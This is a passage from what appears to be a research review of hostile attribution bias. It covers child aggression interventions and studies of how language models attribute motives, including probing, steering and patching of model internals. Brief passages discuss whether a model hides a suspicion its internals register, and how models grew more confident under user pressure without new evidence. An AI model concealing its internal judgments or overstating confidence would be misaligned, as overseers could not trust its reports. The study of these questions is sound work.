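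In early adolescence most of the benefits seemed to vanish, with significant effects on only two of 17 outcomes, but they reappeared in high school. After ninth grade, children in Fast Track scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on antisocial behaviour. In *Social-Information-Processing Patterns Mediate the Impact of Preventive Intervention on Adolescent Antisocial Behavior* (2013), Dodge, Godwin and their colleagues estimated that 27% of this effect came from the children making fewer hostile attributions, thinking of more competent responses, and placing less value on aggression.

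That 27% amounts to about 0.04 standard deviations, and hostile attribution accounts for only part of it. As noted earlier, Fast Track lowered hostile attribution by 0.14 standard deviations, and hostile attribution correlates with aggression at about .16. If that correlation were entirely causal, the change in attribution would reduce aggression by 0.14 × 0.16, or about 0.02 standard deviations, which is about a seventh of the programme's effect after ninth grade. The share could be larger if the stories measure attribution poorly, or smaller if part of the correlation comes from aggression making children suspicious.

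Even the 27% isn't as well established as the overall effect, because the researchers randomly assigned only the Fast Track program, not the drop in suspicion. If the parenting groups persuaded Leo's father to stop hitting him, Leo might become both less suspicious and less aggressive. The analysis could then attribute some of the drop in aggression to his reduced suspicion, even if that contributed nothing.

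Later analyses give very different shares. In one analysis of crime at age 20, a measure of children's social information processing accounted for up to 68% of Fast Track's effect. McCabe and colleagues ran a similar analysis on 657 of the participants at age 31. They used one score for how the children had interpreted situations and planned responses, including hostile attributions, and another for how the children had behaved toward others. Fast Track had improved both scores. It had indirect benefits through the behaviour score for many adult outcomes, including health, employment and criminal convictions, but through the score that included attributions it had them only for a scale of happiness and other personal strengths.

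This result doesn't quite refute Dodge's theory. Suppose a less suspicious child gets into fewer fights and therefore has fewer convictions as an adult. In a model that includes scores for both suspicion and fighting, the effect would appear under fighting, because suspicion made no further difference once fighting was accounted for. The result shows how much the answer depends on which other measures are in the model.

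By age 31, there were also few overall benefits left to explain. At age 25, 59% of the Fast Track group and 69% of the control group had a mental health or substance use problem, but by 31 the figures were 44% and 43%. At 31, people in the Fast Track group were less likely to work full-time (45% against 50%) and more likely to have a drug conviction. McCabe and colleagues note that the control group's drug offences tended to be more serious, and that the same proportion of each group had some paid work.

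In another experiment, 26-year-old men from one of the four Fast Track areas played a computer game against an imaginary opponent who stole some of their winnings. Men who had been in Fast Track stole less in return than the control group, and their testosterone fell while the control group's rose. The opponent's theft was fairly clearly deliberate, so a more charitable view of the opponent probably doesn't explain this restraint. Fast Track also taught self-control, which could explain it.

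Researchers have to give different people different parts of a programme to find out what each part contributes. The Metropolitan Area Child Study Research Group (2002), in *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Preventing Aggression in Urban Settings*, studied about 1,500 high-risk children in 16 schools. The schools were randomly assigned to no programme, a classroom programme, the classroom programme plus small groups on social skills, or all of these plus work with families. Comparing each condition with the one before it shows what the addition achieves, but each had only about four schools, so one unusual school could distort the result. More recently, Karen Bierman and colleagues tested Fast Track's friendship groups alone in a randomized trial with 224 children, and found better social thinking and fewer behaviour problems. But the groups also teach anger control and problem solving,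 so the trial can't isolate the effect of the lessons about intentions.

### Changes from week to week and in the classroom

Besides running trials, researchers can test whether attributions drive aggression by checking whether the same child is more aggressive in weeks when he sees more hostility in others' actions. *Capturing mechanisms of change* explains why this can give a different answer from comparing children with each other. Skilled typists type faster than beginners and make fewer mistakes, but any given typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Similarly, suspicious children might be more aggressive than trusting ones even if a child's aggression didn't change with his suspicions.

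A group of 223 Dutch children aged 7 to 12 filled in short questionnaires once a week for four weeks. In weeks when children scored higher than usual on hostile attribution, they also reported more aggression than usual (β = .30). Hostile attribution and anger control together explained 17% of the week-to-week variation in each child's aggression.

The weekly questions are a poor measure of attribution. Children rated statements such as "This week people were mean to me", which could simply be true for a child who had been in several fights that week. When the children also judged ambiguous stories, their answers correlated with the weekly scores at only .15 to .24. The study therefore shows that children fight more in weeks when they feel badly treated, but it can't show which comes first.

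In 4Rs, a New York classroom programme, teachers use children's books to teach pupils about anger, listening and resolving conflicts. *High quality implementation of 4Rs + MTP increases classroom emotional support* describes an earlier randomized trial that found less hostile attribution and fewer depressive symptoms after one year, and less aggression only after the second. We would expect this order if changes in attribution reduce aggression, but in Fast Track the order was reversed.

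However, observers in the 4Rs trial also found that teachers and pupils treated each other better. Children in a kinder classroom would be right to expect less hostility, so their attributions may have changed because their classmates treated them better. The reports of aggression came from teachers, who knew whether they were teaching the programme. A later trial in 60 schools added coaching for teachers, and teachers again reported less aggression after a year.

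### Computer training with faces

Lessons like BrainPower ask children to think consciously about their judgments. Hiemstra, Orobio De Castro and Thomaes (2018), in *Reducing Aggressive Children's Hostile Attributions*, argue that this may be the wrong approach, because people usually judge hostility automatically. Aggressive children may also be reluctant to give up a suspicion that has protected them. Cognitive bias modification is meant to change the automatic judgment through repeated practice, without requiring people to examine their beliefs.

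One version uses photographs that change gradually from a happy face to an angry one. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* explains that people see two categories rather than a smooth change, and switch from calling the faces happy to calling them angry somewhere in the middle. The training is meant to shift this balance point so that people call more of the ambiguous faces happy.

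Hiemstra and colleagues used sequences of 15 images of faces that ran from happy to angry. On each of five days, the computer first showed a boy each face for half a second, and he judged it happy or angry. This established his balance point, where he switched from "happy" to "angry". The computer then began giving him feedback based on a later switch. If he normally switched after the seventh image, it now counted "happy" as correct up to the ninth. When he called the eighth face angry, the feedback was that he was wrong and the face was happy.

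Ian Penton-Voak and colleagues developed this procedure and reported promising results in 2013. Hiemstra and colleagues then tried it on boys with more serious problems, who attended Dutch special schools and were receiving treatment for their behaviour. In their first experiment, the control group judged the same faces without feedback. Teachers, who didn't know which boys had received the training, rated the boys' aggression and counted every aggressive act for a week before the training and a week after. The second experiment added measures of anger and a game in which the boys judged another player's intentions.

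### Stories, messages and video cameras

Other researchers have trained people with stories instead of faces. In one experiment, they gave 120 university students training toward benign interpretations, training toward hostile ones, or neutral training. The hostile training made students' answers more hostile, but no more than the neutral training did. *Modification of hostile attribution bias reduces self-reported reactive aggressive behaviour in adolescents* (2020) describes a trial of five group sessions with Dutch adolescents.

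A third approach gets children to persuade themselves. For *Can Self-Persuasion Reduce Hostile Attribution Bias in Young Children?* (2019), researchers selected children who often saw hostility and asked them to record a video message for other children, explaining why a story character who had caused harm might not have meant it. The control group just described the stories. In a second experiment, some children heard an adult make the argument, and this worked as well as making it themselves.

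| Training | Who took part | Hostile readings in the training task or similar stories | Aggression afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Penton-Voak) | Healthy adults, and high-risk adolescents in residential care | Fell | Fell, according to participants and staff |
| Faces (Hiemstra) | 59 boys, then 75 boys, in treatment for aggression | Fell in both experiments | No effect in either |
| Stories | 120 university students | Fell compared with neutral training | No effect |
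| Group sessions | Dutch adolescents | Fell | Reactive aggression fell, by self-report, but proactive did not |
| Video messages | 83 children aged 4 to 8, then 121 aged 6 to 9 | Fell in both experiments | Fell on one of four tests |

All the programmes in the table changed people's answers on material like that used in the training. This is the least informative outcome, especially for the faces. A face halfway between happy and angry has no correct label, so the boys weren't learning to judge faces more accurately. They may have learned only which button the computer preferred. (Developers who train a language model to give charitable answers will have to check for the same thing.)

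Judgments in other settings are a better test, but fewer trials include one. In Hiemstra and colleagues' second experiment, the trained boys called more of the faces happy but were as likely as the untrained boys to see hostile intent in the game. Leo could accept that Owen looked happy when he spilled the milk and still think he did it on purpose, in which case the smile would make it worse. BrainPower did better in the puzzle task, perhaps because its lessons dealt with people's reasons for acting.

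The results for aggression are mixed. Dodge's theory predicts a fall in reactive but not proactive aggression, and that pattern is harder to explain by a general wish to please the researchers. But the adolescents reported their own aggression soon after learning to interpret others more charitably. The study of video messages found one significant result in four tests. If the training had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one result would be significant by chance about 19% of the time.

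*Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment* (2025) summarises the trials too favourably. It reports that treatments which reduce hostile attribution have also reduced aggression, with Hiemstra and colleagues' study as an exception. One of the supporting studies it cites, a 2015 experiment that used stories with children aged 10 to 12, had no control group, so the children might have improved anyway. The summary also leaves out the student experiment in the table, and BrainPower's larger trial found no significant difference in teachers' ratings.

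Meta-analyses of cognitive bias modification mostly concern anxiety and depression. In *How to Boost Positive Interpretations?* (2014), for example, Menne-Lothmann, Viechtbauer and colleagues looked at interpretations and mood, not aggression. Hiemstra and colleagues cite two reviews, from 2015 and 2017, which found that such training has moderate effects on the bias and weaker effects on symptoms and behaviour. The trials on aggression seem to follow the same pattern, but there are too few to be very confident. In 2026, Puzzo and colleagues wrote only that changing attributions "may" reduce people's general aggressiveness.

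### How large a trial would have to be

Most of these trials were too small to detect the effect on aggression that we should expect. The correlation between hostile attribution and aggression is .16. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, a course that lowered hostile attribution by a full standard deviation, an excellent result, would lower aggression by only about 0.16 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Among children referred for treatment, where the correlation is nearer .23, they would still need about 300 in each group.

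Hiemstra and colleagues' first experiment included 59 boys, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. Their results therefore don't show that the training had no effect on aggression, but they make it unlikely that a few minutes a day at a computer greatly reduces aggression in aggressive boys.

The same arithmetic is a reason to be wary of the successful trials. When a small trial shows a clear drop in aggression, the drop may be due to chance, or the training may have changed something besides attribution. For example, BrainPower also taught boys what to do when somebody annoys them, and boys who learned that could behave better without changing how they judged other people's intentions.

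Teaching adolescents that people can change may also reduce their aggression. Yeager, Trzesniewski and Dweck (2012), in *An Implicit Theories of Personality Intervention Reduces Adolescent Aggression*, randomly assigned 230 students aged 14 to 16 to six sessions on this idea, to lessons on coping skills, or to no lessons. A month later, students who had learned that people can change behaved less aggressively than those in either comparison group, and after three months they had fewer conduct problems. Under this approach, Leo could still believe that Owen spilled the milk on purpose, as long as he stopped believing that Owen will always be someone who does that.

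## How language models explain other people's ambiguous acts

BrainPower was meant for boys who already saw too much hostility. Before trying anything similar with AI models, developers would need to know whether the models attribute too much hostility or too little. The most detailed evidence comes from two studies in which language models explained why someone had reported a colleague's misconduct. In both, the models attributed less malice than people did.

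### A doctor who reports a colleague

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story that Brotzeller and colleagues had already tested on people. The reader imagines being a physician whose colleague, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells nobody or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

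Readers then rate 12 statements about what Bauer wanted, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The statements cover duty ("do the right thing"), concern for others ("help others"), self-interest ("gain an advantage") and a wish to harm ("humiliate others"). Of the human raters, 125 read that the events had just happened on their team, and 742 read that they had heard about the events some time later. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated both versions. Each model answered 200 times per ending, each time in the role of an ordinary German of a particular age and sex.

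Most of the models, like people, rated Bauer a better person if he reported the fraud, but their ratings of his motives differed from people's. On average, the models rated his concern for others 1.13 points higher than people did and his sense of duty 0.70 points higher. They rated his self-interest 0.91 points lower and his wish to harm 1.07 points lower. In the first-hand version, every model rated Bauer keener to help others when he reported the fraud than when he kept quiet, but people did not. People who thought Bauer wanted to harm somebody also tended to think worse of his character, and this link was weaker in four of the five models.

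Wu and Shi repeated the ratings with newer models: four Claude models from Anthropic and Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model whose internal workings researchers can inspect. When Bauer reported the fraud, all five rated his wish to harm lower than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points. When Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including duty and concern for others, so leniency alone doesn't explain the low ratings.

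These results don't show that the models were wrong, because Bauer is fictional and has no real motives to compare with their answers. If people see too much malice in whistleblowers, the models may be more accurate. The models were also answering as German survey respondents, so their ratings may partly reflect predictions of what such people would say.

The story also differs from an ambiguous provocation. Bauer reported his colleague to a newspaper deliberately, so only his motive is unclear, as when a child says "no, you can't play". The person he harms has done something wrong, and the reader is a bystander. In Dodge and Frame's experiment, aggressive children saw more hostility than other children did only when they imagined being the victim. A model that is charitable to Bauer might therefore be less charitable to another agent that had deleted the model's own files.

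### What people and the model wrote

Wu and Shi also compared Gemma's free answers with those from an earlier study by Brotzeller and colleagues, in which 201 people read a story and explained a character's act in their own words. In the story, an insurance employee called Stephan (or Stephanie) learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice, and either keeps quiet or reports it in one of three ways. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each of the four endings. A Claude model then sorted all the answers by motive without being told which ones people had written.

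Depending on the ending, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people said that Stephan wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues. Gemma gave such a motive in one of 400 completions, compared with about 46 expected at the average human rate. When Stephan reported the problem inside the company, 87% of Gemma's completions mentioned concern for others, compared with 49% of human answers.

The researchers then added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, and 55 to 93% of Gemma's completions named a wish to harm. A sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair left the figure at 0 to 7%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the jump. Gemma can evidently attribute malice, but rarely does until the story supplies a reason. This resembles a low prior combined with a strong response to evidence, although the share of completions that mention malice isn't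 the probability Gemma would give it, since someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of malice will usually write down a likelier motive.

It is hard to say whether Gemma's response to the grudge was reasonable, because nobody showed that version to people. A person with a grudge may still report bad advice mainly because customers are losing money. But readers are usually right to assume that a story mentions a grudge for a reason. An AI agent can't make the same assumption about everything it reads. If one line about an old quarrel made it go from almost never suspecting malice to usually suspecting it, another agent could easily turn it against a colleague.

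### Comparing internal activity with stated ratings

A model might represent an act as malicious internally but leave that out of its answer, perhaps because it was post-trained not to accuse people. Wu and Shi tested this by comparing Gemma's internal activity with its ratings.

They began with 70 everyday events and wrote four versions of each that differed only in the stated motive. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs has a dog, which the lease forbids. Depending on the version, he does it because he believes in following rules, worries about the dog being alone all day, wants the tenant's larger flat, or wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument.

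The researchers gave Gemma each text with a question about the person's motive and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers, just before it answered. For each motive, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize from these numbers whether the text had stated that motive. They then gave Gemma the story about Dr Bauer, applied the probes at the same point, and recorded the rating Gemma was about to give.

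To compare the two, they put the probe's reading and the rating on the same scale. A score of 1 is the average for texts that state the motive, and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite. (They treated duty and the wish to harm as opposites, and likewise concern for others and self-interest.) If Gemma were hiding a suspicion, its rating for malice should be lower than its internal reading. These were the averages in the two conditions that the researchers had chosen in advance for the test:

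| Motive | Internal, reported to hospital | Stated, reported to hospital | Internal, reported to authorities | Stated, reported to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

For the two selfish or malicious motives, the internal readings and the ratings did not differ significantly. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma gives low ratings for malice because it registers little malice internally. For the two benevolent motives, the ratings were much higher than the internal readings. Gemma even rated Bauer as more dutiful than characters whom the text described as acting out of duty.

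The low readings for malice are informative because the probe can detect malice in this kind of story. When the researchers added that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence giving Bauer a reason to resent Schmitt raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

The finding about malice is still less secure than the one about benevolence. The internal readings were 0.12 and 0.15 above the ratings, which is the direction we would expect if Gemma were hiding some suspicion. These differences are at least half as large as the effect of the grudge. They also fall at the edge of their own 95% intervals (−0.12 to 0.06 and −0.15 to 0.06, for rating minus reading). An estimate normally falls well inside its interval, so these intervals may not measure the uncertainty well. Gemma might also register malice in a more complicated form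 that a simple probe would miss. Gemma may have been hiding a weak suspicion, though a strong one seems unlikely.

### Changing the internal activity

A probe can find information in a model that doesn't affect what the model does. Wu and Shi therefore changed Gemma's internal activity directly, a technique called steering. They calculated the average difference between Gemma's activity on texts about a wish to harm and its activity on texts about duty, then added part of that difference to Gemma's activity just before it rated Bauer.

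Adding 88% of the difference raised the malice rating to the human average, so this kind of activity does influence the ratings. However, it also raised the self-interest rating almost to the human average and increased the rating for concern for others, which was already too high. When the researchers instead pushed the activity away from duty, the duty rating hardly changed until they had applied about 80% of the difference, then dropped steeply. When the duty rating matched the human average, the rating for concern for others was 0.81 points too low. No adjustment made Gemma's full set of ratings resemble the human ones.

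This would be a problem for a developer who wanted a model to be a little more suspicious, since the obvious adjustment also changes how it rates other motives. Training the model to mention malice more often might not help either. Wu and Shi point out that its answers could then differ from what it represents internally, as already happens with duty. They could examine the internal activity of only one small model, and the Claude models might produce similar ratings in a different way. The results also don't show whether the charitable bias comes from the training text or from later training.

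### Explaining a slight to the person who felt it

Models seem less charitable at first glance in *Reading Too Much Into It?* (Fong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers created MentalLoom, a set of 604 short accounts of ambiguous encounters, each told by the person on the receiving end. In one, Mark offers to help the narrator load a car, puts a single box in the trunk and goes to check his phone. Eight models listed as many plausible explanations as they could for each encounter, and another model classified the explanations. Two psychologists checked a sample of the classifications and mostly agreed with them.

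Overall, 30.5% of the explanations were negative and 17.6% were positive. But when the classifier considered only what an explanation implied about the narrator, 9.7% were negative and 18.2% were positive. Two of the eight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, still gave slightly more negative than positive explanations on this measure.

Negative explanations weren't always hostile. "She felt overwhelmed" counted as negative because it mentions distress, and so did "She was stressed but wanted to help you". The 9.7% figure is closer to a measure of hostile attribution, since it covers explanations in which the other person rejects, blames, dislikes or wants to hurt the narrator. But the positive category for the narrator included reassuring explanations that had nothing to do with the narrator personally, which made positive explanations look more common.

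We can't tell whether 9.7% is high or low, because no people did the same task. MentalLoom's design also makes some negative explanations likely, because the researchers kept only encounters with a natural negative reading and asked for as many explanations as possible. A model could list "Mark resents you" while giving it a very low probability, and the models presented about 94% of their first explanations only as possibilities. This may be why hostile explanations appeared here but hardly ever in Gemma's completions about Stephan, which each had to finish a single sentence.

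Fong and colleagues also found that when the user first described symptoms of depression, the models' negative explanations rose to 38.9%, but explanations favourable to the user also rose, to 20.7%. The models may have been reassuring the user by attributing the other person's behaviour to unrelated troubles.

The user then asked about the same encounter three more times without adding any facts, and finally said that they needed a clear answer. Even when the user hadn't mentioned any symptoms, 37% of the explanations in the last reply were favourable to the narrator and 7% were unfavourable. The share presented as mere possibilities had fallen from about 94% to 61%. The wording of the last question explained only part of this change, because the models were less certain and less reassuring when the researchers asked the same question at the start of a conversation. The models therefore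 became more confident without any new evidence, which is an error in updating, though in these conversations it mostly favoured charitable explanations.

An earlier study suggests that how a model interprets an ambiguous act may depend on what the user already believes. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash the same 24 questions about ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who had become unusually cold. By the researchers' strict standard, only 9 of the 72 answers left the matter open. Even a cautiously worded answer failed if it favoured one reading or gave advice that depended on one. The models built on the user's interpretation in 36% of answers when users described their own experience, compared with 19% when they described someone else's.

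If this is typical, Leo might hear that Owen probably spilled the milk on purpose, and Owen might hear that Leo overreacted. The study was small, and one researcher coded all the answers without a formal reliability check. The answers are also from March 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

### Nobody seems to have used the standard stories

No published study appears to test language models on the stories that psychologists use to measure hostile attribution, such as Dodge's playground stories or the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire. Lyu and colleagues used models only to score people's answers to that questionnaire. Existing studies therefore can't place a model on the same scale as aggressive children or paranoid adults.

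The questionnaire's mix of accidental, ambiguous and intentional acts would also help distinguish a model with a low prior for hostility, which should still recognize the intentional acts, from one that has merely learned to excuse people and would excuse those acts too.

However, models have probably seen the questionnaire and many papers about it during pretraining, so they might recognize it and give the answers expected of a well-adjusted adult. It would be better to write new stories with the same three kinds of act. Researchers could also tell each story twice, once with a stranger as the victim and once with the model itself, for example as an agent whose files another agent has deleted. This would show whether a model is less charitable when it is the victim, as aggressive children are. The answers still might not predict what the model would do as an agent, since it may behave differently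 when it can accuse or punish others than when it answers questions about a story.

### Do models see agents that aren't there?

Gemma's charitable reading of Bauer doesn't show whether models over-detect agency, because a model could interpret people's motives generously and still attribute every accident to a person. Researchers have given models several tasks that involve telling agents from objects. Two of the three studies below include cases with no agent, though none of the three was designed to measure over-detection.

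Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tested whether four small models can distinguish people from other causes in text, and located parts of each network that the distinction depends on. They gave the models pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for something like a storm. The models got both sentences right in 45 to 50% of pairs, compared with 25% by chance. But a pair counted as wrong whether a model predicted that a person flooded the bridge or that a storm inspected it, so the score doesn't show which mistake was more common.

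*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) adapts an experiment done with babies. In half of its 200 videos, a person or animal moves to one of two objects. In the other half, a swinging pendulum pushes something lifeless, such as a ball, toward one of the two objects. The objects then swap places, and the viewer chooses which of two pictures shows what happens next.

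Someone who thinks the mover wants a particular object should expect it to go to that object's new position. For a girl or a dog, this was the correct answer. For a ball it was wrong, because a pushed ball should go to the same place as before. Treger and Ullman report only how often people and models were right, but we can treat the errors about pushed objects as false detections of a goal:

| Viewer | Expected a person or animal to follow the object (correct) | Expected a pushed thing to follow the object (false detection) |
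|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% |

The table leaves out four other models that did no better overall than guessing. Of the rest, only GPT-5.2 made more false detections than people. By the usual signal detection calculation, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were about equally good at telling the two kinds of video apart, but GPT-5.2 was too ready to expect goals, while Claude often failed to expect them even of people. This difference is too large to be chance, so whether AI models over-detect goals may depend on the model. But a model could also choose the wrong picture because it overlooked the pendulum or simply associated the ball with the nearby object. The explanations the models gave with their choices might help to distinguish these cases.

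The closest thing to a direct test uses moving triangles. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed nine models 12 short clips of two triangles. In four clips, one triangle does something such as coaxing or mocking the other. In another four, one chases or follows the other, and in the last four, both drift at random. The models received each clip as a grid of 16 numbered still frames and described what happened. Three other models scored how much intention each description implied, from 0 to 5.

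For the clips with coaxing and mocking, the models averaged 2.3, while adults in an earlier study averaged 4.3. The models may have scored lower because they had trouble following movement from still frames, rather than because they were less likely to attribute intentions. When the researchers reversed the order of the frames for four of the models, the average scores hardly changed, whereas Heider and Simmel's viewers told very different stories when they saw the film backwards.

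The drifting triangles matter more here, because their movements weren't meant to suggest any intention. The models averaged 0.92 for these clips. Zhang and colleagues report how far the models' scores were from the adults', which implies that adults averaged about 0.5. The models therefore attributed less intention than adults did to the clips meant to show it, and slightly more to the drifting triangles.

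That is weak evidence of over-detection, since there were only four drifting clips, and people scored the human descriptions while models scored the models' descriptions. But another result fits Andersen's account of false detections in people. When four of the models saw only one still frame from each clip, their average score for the drifting triangles rose from 0.98 to 1.48. With less evidence about how the triangles moved, the models may have relied more on what they expected two triangles in an animation to be doing. Each model described each frame only once, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, an AI agent might be most likely to imagine a culprit when it has only part of the log.

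## Whether a model's biases come from its training text or from later training

Developers who want to make a model more or less suspicious need to know where its biases came from, because a bias from pretraining may survive changes to later training, while one created by post-training should be easier to remove. Wu and Shi tried to find the source of the charitable view of whistleblowers, but the pretrained version of Gemma used so little of the rating scale that the comparison was uninformative. Researchers have learned more about the origins of other biases.

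### Swapping the training data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) considers pretraining, instruction tuning and chance as possible sources of bias. Instruction tuning is a form of post-training in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers. Chance plays a part because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so training the same model on the same data with a different seed produces a slightly different model.

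Itzhak and colleagues took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had tuned them on different sets of instructions. OLMo's set, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, and T5's set, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each model on its own set and on the other model's set, using three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 12 new models. If the instructions cause the biases, OLMo and T5 should show similar biases after training on the same set. If pretraining causes them, the OLMo models should show similar biases whichever set they were trained on. If chance dominates, models that differ only in their seed should differ in their biases as much as any others.

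The researchers tested each model for 32 biases by asking two versions of a question, one of which contained something that tends to bias people. For example, a model in the role of a manager chose what share of some testing equipment to allocate to a project. In one version, the researchers first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. They converted the difference between the answers into a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. They then checked which models had similar scores across the 32 biases.

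Individual scores depended heavily on the random seed. T5 trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring its own group in three otherwise identical runs. But the models' full lists of scores were more alike among models with the same pretraining than among models trained on the same instructions. An algorithm given no information about the models' origins sorted them into two groups, which separated OLMo from T5 with two exceptions. Six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

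The effect of pretraining was not very large, though. The average distance between the lists was 11% smaller for models with the same pretraining than for models with different pretraining, and 4% smaller for models with the same instructions than for models with different instructions. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the pretraining comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training text. To do that, researchers would have to pretrain the same design on two different bodies of text, which is expensive.

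The clearest example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Both pretrained models scored close to zero. After instruction tuning by their developers, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues tuned each model on the other's instructions, each model's average score kept its sign. So pretraining seems to have determined how each model would respond to later training, even though the pretrained models showed hardly any bias.

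Hostile attribution was not among the 32 biases. These are the average scores for the four that come closest to it or to the over-detection of agency:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining acts by character, not circumstances | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Attributing human qualities to things | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Favouring one's own group | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
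| Giving more weight to negative information | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

The models showed almost no tendency to explain people's actions by their character, although this is a well-known human bias. Either they didn't learn it from human text or the test didn't bring it out. The scores for negative information follow the instruction tuning rather than the pretraining, contrary to the overall pattern, but the runs varied so much that this may be chance. We therefore can't tell from a combined result for 32 biases where hostile attribution would come from.

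### The Knobe effect

More direct evidence concerns the Knobe effect, named after the philosopher Joshua Knobe, which is a bias in judging intention. People more often call a side effect deliberate when it is harmful than when it is helpful, even when the person responsible foresaw it and was equally indifferent to it in both cases.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested for this effect with stories. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, even though he knows it will kill babies, because he doesn't care. The model rates how intentionally he caused their deaths, from 0 (not intentional) to 10 (fully intentional). In other stories, the side effect is good and the character is just as indifferent to it.

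The Knobe effect may not be an error, because people who say that Bill killed the babies "intentionally" may partly be blaming him. The stories also make clear what Bill knew, whereas Leo has to guess whether Owen noticed the milk carton. But if harm by itself makes an act seem more deliberate, the effect could contribute to hostile attribution, since an ambiguous provocation always involves harm.

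The researchers used 40 stories with harmful side effects and 40 with helpful ones. They compared the pretrained versions of three models with fine-tuned versions, which had received further training. Each version rated every story 283 times. The human figures come from an earlier study by Zucchelli and colleagues, in which 22 people rated 20 of the stories.

| Rater | Harmful side effects | Helpful side effects | Difference |
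|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, pretrained | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

Fine-tuning strengthened the effect in all three models. The difference ended up about half as large as in humans for Llama and Mistral, and somewhat larger than in humans for Gemma. In a larger, 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, fine-tuning raised the difference from 0.39 to 6.07, nearly twice the human figure.

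The fine-tuned models in the table also rated helpful side effects as more intentional than people did. They may be more likely than people to call any foreseen side effect deliberate, whether good or bad. The larger Gemma doesn't fit this, since it rated helpful side effects only 3.76.

The results don't show that fine-tuning created the Knobe effect. A pretrained model has learned only to continue text, so it may answer a rating question with almost any number, as the pretrained Gemma apparently did in the whistleblower study. Including stories about obviously deliberate acts and obvious accidents would have helped to check this. If the pretrained models had rated those alike too, their small Knobe effect would be very weak evidence that they lacked the bias. Raimondi and colleagues themselves suspect that the tendency was already latent in the training text, and that fine-tuning brought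 it out by teaching the models to make consistent judgments.

### Locating the effect inside the models

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Raimondi and colleagues recorded these numbers at the end of each prompt and compared the averages for harmful and helpful stories. The averages hardly differed at any layer in the pretrained versions, but they differed markedly in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned versions.

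To test whether this activity affected the ratings, the researchers ran each story through both versions of a model. They replaced the numbers the fine-tuned version had computed at one layer with those from the pretrained version, then let the fine-tuned version's remaining layers produce the rating. They repeated this for every layer. At the most effective layer, the Knobe effect dropped to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and 0.03 in Gemma.

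This method, called patching, is less precise than it looks from those figures. The replacement discards everything the fine-tuned model has computed about the story by that layer, including information unrelated to harm. The difference would also disappear if the patched model gave every story the same rating.

The patched models lost less than two percentage points on average across four general tests. However, Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%. None of the four tests measures whether a patched model can still tell a deliberate act from an accident, which developers would need to know before using patching to make an agent less suspicious.

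### "We are" and "they are"

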